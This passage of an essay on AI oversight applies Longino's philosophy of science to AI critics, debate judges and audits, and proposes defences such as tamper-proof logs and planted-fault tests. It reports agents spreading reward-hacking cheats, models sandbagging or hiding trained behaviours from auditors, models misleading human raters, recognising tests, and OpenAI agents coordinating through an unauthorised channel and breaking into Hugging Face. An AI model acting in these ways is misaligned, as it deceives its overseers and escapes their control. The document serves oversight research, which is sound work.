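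The scores in the table are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. A judge therefore can't score well by approving everything. If 61 per cent of solutions were correct, a judge that accepted them all would be 61 per cent accurate but score only 0.38.

| Task and models (strong / judge) | Solution only | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
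|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
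| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique. Letting the two sides rebut each other changed the scores little and sometimes lowered them. In mathematics, hearing the author defend the solution lowered all three judges' scores. Debate beats the author's defence for gpt-oss in mathematics, but it does no better there than showing the judge the solution alone. By that stricter comparison, debate clearly helped only in the first four rows.

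Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only judges above a capability threshold, which depends on the kind of task. Below it, a judge summarises the critic instead of checking its claims, or makes basic arithmetic mistakes when it does check. For example, the gpt-oss judge did some of its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one.

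A judge's general ability doesn't fully explain whether it benefits from a critic. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5 per cent of the logic puzzles by itself and benefited greatly, while the gpt-oss judge could solve 59 per cent of the programming problems and didn't benefit. According to Elasky and colleagues, a judge benefits if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and if the judge checks what the critic says. Before relying on AI critics, a developer could test for both conditions on problems with known answers. Five pairs of models is a small sample, though, and the rule may not hold for questions without checkable answers.

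Even the judges that benefited may have mostly been copying a better critic. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, meaning the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The cases that fooled the critic were probably harder, which could explain some of the gap, but Elasky and colleagues suspect "rubber stamping". They accepted a reader's objection that a critic who is free to agree isn't an opponent, so the set-up is closer to an elaborate grading system than to debate. Their results are encouraging for checking honest work with few resources, but they are much weaker evidence about a critic that is trying to mislead the judge.

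Weak judges may do better with critics who cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average than with debate, but stronger judges did 3 to 4 per cent worse. The weakest judges may have found it easier to follow an agreed chain of steps than to choose between two skilled opponents. However, cooperating consultants could agree on a mistake.

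### Which of Longino's conditions debate meets

Researchers who study debate don't discuss Longino's conditions, but comparing debate with those conditions reveals some gaps. Of the conditions, debate comes closest to meeting the one for public standards. The debaters and the judge all know the question and the rules, so a debater who avoids the question can lose. Debate is a good way to point out failures, but it gives no one a way to challenge the standards, because nobody in a debate can argue that the question itself is wrong. If the question is whether a clinic's chatbot answers accurately in English, neither debater has any reason to mention the patients who write in Somali.

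Debate only partly meets the venue condition. The two debaters can challenge any claim, but no one else can, and outsiders may never see the transcript. A developer could publish the transcripts of important debates and invite people to submit objections that both debaters missed.

Uptake is limited to the judge, who can change their mind. Debaters usually have to defend the same answer, however good the criticism. If the developer trains on the results, the AI system also changes over time, possibly for the worse. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 experiments in which debate training reduced reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading), but also work in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

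Debaters are often copies of one model, so the judge hears only one perspective, even though the debaters' equal time and ability resemble tempered equality. If both copies share a background assumption, neither will challenge it, and the judge will hear a vigorous argument that misses the real problem. Longino's remedy for shared assumptions is criticism from outside the community, which a developer could imitate by adding critics built by other companies.

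### Whether different models make different mistakes

Adding models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. To measure this, Goel and colleagues started from a simple comparison. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results would match on 82 per cent. The measure of similarity is

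(observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches).

If the models actually match on 91 per cent of questions, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the models match no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always succeed and fail together. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to also account for whether two models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

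They applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, and the cause is still unclear.

Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. They had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 per cent correct. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. The preference remained for all nine judges after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. An AI critic may therefore be too lenient on mistakes it would have made itself.

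Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli treated their majority verdict as correct. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. On two similar sets of questions, the best member was more accurate than the whole panel.

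When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Kohli calculates that this figure would have been about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem either, because the most similar pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model.

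Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to fewer than three independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to roughly four to six, so people share errors too, but less than these models do. Newer models now exist, and the tasks are much simpler than reviewing a safety evaluation, so a developer would need to repeat the measurement with its own critics and tasks. It could then choose the critics whose mistakes overlap least, even if some are slightly less accurate.

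Differences between critics also seem to affect whether discussion helps. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false beliefs about a topic, showed them a debate, and then let them confer. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. When the copies did not have to agree, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the only judge with the wrong answer.

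Panels of seven judges with a mixture of models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent after conferring. In these panels, judges in a wrong minority were more likely to change their answers than judges in a right one. Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personas, so the mixture of models may not explain all of the improvement. The result is still encouraging for Longino's claim that criticism should come from many points of view, because the same kind of discussion slightly worsened the results of panels of seven identical judges.

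### How cheating spreads between agents

AI critics that can see each other's work may also learn bad behavior from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular ones. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing the test, or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

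Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file, which showed what teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Good criticism wasn't enough to prevent this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents who then read the file cheated too. They may have treated a rejected cheat as a useful example, since it was the only code they had seen that passed the test. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats would reduce cheating.

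Warnings worked much better if they came before the automatic check had accepted the cheat. After an honest agent posted a message in the team's chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82 per cent if it was already labelled as accepted. In another experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance only reduced cheating from 96 to 68 per cent.

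These agents responded to criticism until something official contradicted it. A team of AI reviewers might do the same if the first verdict they see has a label such as "approved". The developer could hide all verdicts until every reviewer has finished, and circulate objections before anyone marks the work as accepted. This inference extends Vaid's results from programmers to reviewers, and the experiments did not test teams of reviewers.

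Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. After three more rounds, 30 per cent of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent where they posted warnings.

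The effect isn't universal. When Vaid showed an accepted cheat to Claude Opus 5.5, the model followed the rule and reported the faulty test all 84 times. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks involved programming, and most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A developer should therefore test its critics in a group as well as alone, and expect that the results may vary with the model and the task.

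### Rules for a community of AI agents

Törnberg thinks that better models alone won't solve problems like these, and that groups of AI agents need their own institutions. Törnberg opens with the unauthorised coordination among OpenAI's agents in July 2026, an example of how a group can act in ways its designers never intended. Three of Törnberg's proposed principles apply most directly to AI critics.

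To protect independence, an institution should choose reviewers from different operators and, if possible, different model families. Each reviewer should record its verdict independently, and the institution should note which model produced it. Kohli's results suggest that using different families is not enough to ensure independence, but the record would at least let people measure which models tend to make errors on the same cases.

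To encourage criticism and correction, the institution should treat every accepted claim as provisional. It should reward agents for repeating earlier work and raising substantive challenges, as well as for new results. Its records should link each claim to later work that relies on it. If someone finds a mistake in a test of whether a model can copy itself, for example, the developer could immediately list every safety decision that used the result.

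Törnberg's third requirement is that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for what an agent does. An agent can easily shed a bad reputation, but its operator can lose money, access or the right to take part. This requirement also suggests a rule for counting opinions, though Törnberg doesn't propose it. If one developer runs 500 of the 520 AI critics on a panel, the panel should count those 500 as one participant, however many comments they submit, just as it would if they were fake accounts run by one person.

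Törnberg has put several of these ideas into practice in MoltJournal, a scientific journal for autonomous research agents, which submit and review papers through a software interface. Agents' operators have to contribute reviews as well as papers. The journal assesses a paper's soundness separately from its importance, and it can correct papers after publication. Its rules are machine-readable, and a public log records its decisions. Törnberg designed and runs the journal, and presents it as an illustration, not as proof that the rules work. Compulsory reviewing, for instance, could lead to careless reviews or to operators agreeing to praise each other's papers. Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews as well.

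In the proposed test, researchers would give groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources, and change only the rules. They could include papers with known errors and count how many of the errors each group finds. They would have to check separately whether the agents stayed within their instructions, because a rule that makes a group better at finding errors might also make it better at coordinating without permission.

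A researcher could compare different rules for criticism among AI critics in an afternoon, whereas nobody can rerun the history of a human scientific community under different rules. Suppose four groups of 20 agents review the same 50 safety evaluations, ten of which contain a fault the researcher planted. Two groups write their verdicts independently before any discussion, and two discuss the evaluations from the start. Within each pair, only one group has to answer every objection it receives. The researcher then compares how many planted faults each group finds and how many false alarms it raises, and repeats the test with other models.

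If the groups that had to answer objections did no better, that would be evidence against using Longino's uptake condition as a rule for AI critics. It would not show that people can do without the condition, since people and AI agents may respond to criticism differently.

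## Testing whether a system could deceive the community

Planting known errors shows how well a group of critics finds ordinary mistakes, but it shows less about how well they would judge a system that can influence what they see.

In Longino's account, critics bring different assumptions to evidence that none of them controls. In AI oversight, though, the agent under review might be able to delete lines from the log of what it did overnight. A security engineer, a nurse and a statistician might interpret the remaining lines differently, but none of them would see the deleted ones.

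If each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a fault that the evidence reveals, ten independent reviewers will find it 97 per cent of the time. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that the system has removed every trace of the fault, their chance of finding it falls to 78 per cent, and adding reviewers cannot raise it above 80 per cent. Altered evidence that points to the wrong answer is worse still. If it makes each reviewer right less than half the time, adding reviewers makes their majority verdict less accurate.

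Diversity is still useful in one way here, because a critic from another field may ask who kept the log and suggest comparing it with records the agent could not access.

### Fraud in science

Scientists face a similar problem when a colleague invents data. Cyril Burt, a British psychologist, studied identical twins who had grown up apart, and presented the results as evidence that intelligence is largely inherited. He reported the same correlation between the twins' scores, 0.771, in 1955 and 1966, although the number of pairs had grown from 21 to 53. New data almost never leave a correlation unchanged to three decimal places. Psychologists had journals, agreed methods and many opponents of Burt's views, but Leon Kamin did not draw attention to the coincidence until the 1970s, after Burt had died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Stephen Jay Gould with bringing the falsification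 to wide attention in 1981, though some of Burt's defenders have blamed carelessness.

Researchers found evidence against Andrew Wakefield's claims about the MMR vaccine sooner. By 2002 they had studied more than half a million Danish children and found no link between the vaccine and autism. The study counted heavily against the claim, but it could not show that Wakefield had misreported the original 12 cases. An investigation prompted by the journalist Brian Deer showed this by comparing the paper with the patients' medical records. *The Lancet* did not retract the paper until 2010.

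Burt's critics could have found the clue in his published papers, but Wakefield's critics needed records that readers of the paper did not have. The Danish study shows that independent evidence can refute a claim before anyone uncovers the deception. A hospital could likewise learn from its injury records that a chatbot is dangerous without knowing why the chatbot passed its tests.

These cases are only a rough guide to how long a deception might last, because historians know only about the frauds that were caught. The average for all frauds may be longer.

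### Work that looks right to everyone

An AI system might mislead a whole community in at least four ways. Its work could look right to every reviewer, it could behave differently when tested, it could persuade many people at once, or its reasoning could stop being visible.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment on work that only looks right. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models on human approval. Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes each to judge answers to questions about long stories, and ten students had ten minutes each to judge computer programs. Training barely improved the model's work, but people approved it more often. In one version of the story task, they accepted 65 per cent of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 41 per cent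 before training. Acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to identify the right answer. The automatic judge that scored the model's arguments during training received none of the story. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the misleading behaviour disappeared.

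They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human judges. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately and that this was realistic. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often it happens in normal training. Their criticism seems right for tasks where the model can find the answer and the judge can check it. The original result may still apply to scalable oversight, where judges often can't check the answer, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

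Recchia and colleagues found with their freelancers that having time to check does not always help. The same paper reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people who talked to a model did better on factual questions than either people or the model alone. Participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who sent none did best. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy raises the score but provides no oversight, because it fails when the model is wrong about something the person doesn't know.

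A community could follow the same strategy without noticing. If each specialist checks the part they understand and trusts the system on everything else, a fault in a part nobody understands will pass unanimously.

### Different behaviour under test

A system that could tell when it was being tested might behave well only during tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

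These scores probably overstate how often models notice tests unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. Other researchers look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study that found such signs in about 26 per cent of the problems in a popular programming benchmark, and in under 1 per cent of real conversations.

Models' ability to recognise tests is well established, but it is less clear whether they act on it. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), when Anthropic reduced the test awareness that Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small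 effects on the answers of several openly available models. In other work it cites, the effects differed between models in both size and direction, so the effect on behaviour has to be measured for each model.

Training can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* describes training by OpenAI that reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

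### Persuasion and hidden reasoning

Evidence on persuading many people at once comes mostly from politics. In experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, published in *Science* in December 2025, almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Training or instructing a model to be persuasive had more effect than using a bigger model or tailoring the conversation to each person. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

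A safety review is different because reviewers can compare notes and look for independent evidence. But reviewers often ask a system to explain its own work, and if they all do, they will all have heard from the same advocate. A panel could reduce this risk by keeping some members from talking to the system. It could also share transcripts of every conversation, so members would notice if the system gave a nurse and an engineer incompatible explanations.

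Reviewers have also relied on the reasoning that many models write out before answering. This text has been useful because any mention of being in a test gives critics something specific to investigate. But the absence of a mention is little evidence that the model is unaware of the test. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which models that did not write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1 per cent of the time, although their behaviour did not clearly suggest that they were unaware of them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

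Losing a model's written reasoning would be worse for a community of critics than for a single monitor. Written reasoning is one of the few kinds of internal evidence that a lawyer or a nurse can read without help. Without it, the remaining internal evidence would be measurements of the model's activity that only a few specialists can interpret, and everyone else would have to trust those specialists.

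### Blind audits

Researchers can test whether a model could deceive a community by training one to hide something and asking people to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded and to conceal this objective. The teams knew neither the objective nor how the model had acquired it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that a team that could only send the model queries failed, while the teams that succeeded had access to the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

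That is encouraging, but one failure doesn't prove that queries are never enough. The result also can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, and outside auditors rarely get access to either.

Auditors did much worse in a later exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means concealing an ability, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. A red team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that did not, and gave some of them odd but harmless habits to test for false alarms. The auditors had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and measure activity inside the models.

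They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labeling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

The exercise may have been harder than real auditing, because the red team trained the models specifically to defeat the auditors. It may have been easier in some ways, since a model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might resist retraining. Taylor and colleagues had only one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice round, so they give no general detection rate. The false accusations matter as much as the missed sandbagger, because a community that suspects every system will eventually catch a deceptive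 one but give warnings that nobody can act on.

Human audits of this kind are expensive, and a team can't repeat one after learning the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator and ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. Each of their 56 models had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring one country's interests or inventing citations. A run succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

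The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best extra tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model. The success rate averaged over all the tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest kind of training and 22.2 per cent for the hardest.

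The investigator often had the right evidence but misunderstood it. For example, one model became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. They don't discuss Longino, but their observation supports her case for varied critics.

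Other successes in these tests may depend on the hidden behaviour being fairly obvious. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that worked on all seven AuditBench models it was tried on. These were chosen from 13 because they showed the behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested auditors on medical models with planted biases. Auditors working from a model's answers and written reasoning did better the more often the model stated its bias (a correlation of 0.79). A system that deceived people competently would presumably state its bias less often.

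### Measuring what reviewers miss

A community can measure its own performance before anyone relies on its verdict. The following procedure combines methods from several fields, but nobody has yet tried all of it on an AI oversight panel.

1. An outside body plants known faults in the material under review and keeps the list secret. It also includes material that it has checked carefully and believes to be sound.
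2. Two teams search separately, and each submits its findings before seeing the other's.
3. The outside body calculates how many planted faults the reviewers caught, how many false alarms they raised, and how far the two teams' lists of genuine faults overlap.
4. In another round, the reviewers examine several models, some of which a red team has trained to hide a behaviour. They repeat the exercise with fresh models at each level of access.

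Suppose the outside body plants 40 faults and the reviewers catch 34, or 85 per cent. With only 40 faults, luck could have affected the result. A standard way to allow for this is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of planted faults and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

If reviewers catch 34 of 40 planted faults, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 71 to 93 per cent. Suppose they also find 51 genuine faults. A catch rate of 85 per cent would imply that there are 60 in total, with nine still unfound. A rate of 93 per cent would leave about four unfound, and a rate of 71 per cent would leave about 21. Planting 400 faults and catching 340 would narrow the interval to between 81 and 88 per cent, but 400 convincing faults would take a long time to write.

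Real reviewers may do much worse than 85 per cent. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44 per cent of the errors and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of the correct assessments. They also seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21 per cent of them where the AI system was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right. A panel should therefore record both whether reviewers noticed a fault and what they did about it.

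The overlap between the two teams gives a separate estimate. Suppose one team finds 60 genuine faults, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's faults. If it finds faults in general at that rate, its 50 are half of the total, which is therefore

60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

Together the teams have found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different faults, which leaves an estimated 20 unfound. Allowing only for chance, the total could be anywhere from about 84 to 115. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

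This estimate is useful because even a long list of faults doesn't show how many remain. In the public red-teaming competitions, for example, more attempts kept producing more successful attacks. But the method assumes that the teams work independently and that no fault is much harder to find than the others. If the teams include AI critics, the organiser should also keep them from copying each other.

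The estimate is too low when some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose a system has 50 easy faults, each of which a team has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, each with a 10 per cent chance. Each team will find about 55 faults, and 41 or 42 will be on both lists. The formula gives a total of roughly 73, less than half the true figure of 150. By that estimate, only four or five faults remain to be found, when there are more than 80.

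### Faults that nobody can see

Concealed faults are the extreme case. Suppose the system in the example where the teams listed 60 and 50 faults has another 100 that no reviewer could find with the available evidence. Neither team lists any of them, so the estimated total is still 100 when the true total is 200.

The catch rate for planted faults also leaves out faults whose evidence the system has removed and faults that appear only when no test is running. Somebody thought of each of the 40 planted faults and knew how to write it, and the faults stay in the material for reviewers to find. Catching 34 of them shows only how well reviewers find faults of that kind.

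Experiments with hidden behaviours suggest that this is a practical problem. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to serve the interests of a particular person or group. Five auditing techniques detected the loyalty 0 per cent of the time when the auditors did not know whom it served, and detection rose only modestly when they did. Two teams searching without this knowledge would both have missed the loyalty, and their estimate of what they had missed could not have reflected it.

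Methods that do well on planted deception may fail on deception that nobody planted. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had been almost perfect at recognising deliberately sabotaged programs, and it did no better than chance on the misleading answers their training had produced. The doubts about their training apply here too, but other work has found a similar problem. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise a model's lies from measurements of its internal activity. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training. They averaged 0.67 on new kinds of lies, and on one kind they did no better than guessing.

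The round with deceptive models reduces but does not remove this problem. A red team can train models that leave less evidence than an ordinary fault does, and different red teams will have different ideas. If reviewers identified all ten deceptive models in a test, they could still be missing about a quarter of such models. They would need a perfect score on about 60 to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that they miss fewer than one in twenty, and the claim would apply only to models like the ones tested.

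### Evidence the system cannot alter

The most useful remedy is evidence the system cannot alter. A separate computer can record every file an agent opens and every message it sends, and the agent should not have permission to edit those records. Someone outside the team that built the agent should occasionally perform a harmless action and check that it appears in the records.

Complete records would show that an agent had deleted its own log, but not how it will behave in the future. They also help only if they cover every channel, and the OpenAI agents that coordinated in July 2026 used a channel that the company had not authorised.

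Developers can alter evidence too. An auditor who checks a hiring model for bias may have to rely on answers that the developer supplies. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that changing a few answers may be enough to hide unfairness. If a developer altered 20 of 1,000 answers and the auditor could verify 50 chosen at random, the auditor would have a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one altered answer. Verifying 200 would raise this to 99 per cent. The paper also proposes a way to run the audit that prevents the developer from tailoring its changes to the auditor's questions.

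### Access to the inside of the model

Auditors can also measure a model's internal activity, which is harder to fake than its answers. Goyal and colleagues studied small models whose developer sometimes reported the response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. An auditor who saw only the reported decisions detected these substitutions no better than chance, however many queries were available. Access to the model's internal layers improved detection considerably.

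Detectors for lies in language models scored 0.92 when trained on 100 examples with access to one internal layer, slightly better than detectors trained on 3,000 examples without internal access. Access to more layers added little for most of the models. A developer worried about trade secrets might therefore be able to offer limited access. But the layers that helped differed between tasks, so a regulator should not fix one level of access for every audit.

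Access to a model's internals does not guarantee detection, however. In AuditBench, tools that inspected or altered a model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that only sent it prompts. The internal tools helped somewhat with the easiest models, but they lowered the investigator's success rate by almost four percentage points on average for models with the stronger training against confessing. Taylor and colleagues found that internal measurements correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also flagged harmless ones.

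Permission to train the model may be more valuable, at least against sandbagging. In the exercise, training on a single correct answer from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was a poor way to tell which models were sandbagging. But a developer can measure how dangerous a model could be without knowing whether it is sandbagging, by training it to perform as well as it can and then testing it.

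Outsiders seldom get this kind of access. After the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

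Deeper access usually means fewer critics, and a handful of insiders may share the same assumptions. A developer could reduce this problem by letting a wider panel choose the experiments that people with access run. A nurse without access to the model's weights could still ask whether its internal activity changes when a patient appears to be real.

### What replication adds

Repeating a test protects against bad luck and careless work. If three laboratories get the same result from the same questions, a mistake by one of them is unlikely to explain it. But if the model recognises the questions as a test, all three will make the same error.

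A useful replication therefore uses different evidence. The second laboratory could write its own scenarios, or study records of real use with the users' consent. Li and colleagues suggest that evaluators report how recognisable a test is as a test, alongside its results. Three of the models they examined rated records from many current benchmarks as very likely to be tests, so critics should discount good behaviour on those benchmarks.

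Replication works best where deception would eventually have visible effects. If the vaccine caused autism, vaccinated children in Denmark would have had higher rates of it than unvaccinated children, whatever Wakefield claimed. A chatbot that gives patients dangerous advice should likewise leave traces in hospital records. But if the danger is a rare act of sabotage, the records would reveal it only after the harm was done.

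### What a clean verdict permits

Some faults will escape all these methods, so a panel also has to limit what its approval allows. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit protocol called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation), which produces a restricted claim instead of a score. Evaluators can also refuse to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

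Refusing was honest, but a developer still has to decide what to do with the model. Reviewers could instead give a restricted verdict, stating that they found no sign of hidden biological skills after training the model to do its best on the relevant tests. They would also report that they caught 34 of 40 planted faults and had no access to the model's internal activity. The verdict would cover only one version of the model, used by the developer's own staff for 90 days, with its actions recorded on a separate system.

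The restrictions should be tighter when a mistake would be harder to reverse. A company can withdraw an email-drafting model within a day, but it can't recall a model after releasing the weights. A finding of no deception should therefore not be enough to justify releasing the weights if it rests mainly on the model's behaviour in tests it could recognise as tests. A suspicious result should lead to further experiments before anyone declares the model deceptive, since the auditors in the sandbagging exercise accused every harmless model.

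Passing a review should never give a system control of the safeguards that the review relied on. If an agent passes and the company then assigns it to maintain the activity logs, the next panel will be judging the agent on evidence the agent controls.
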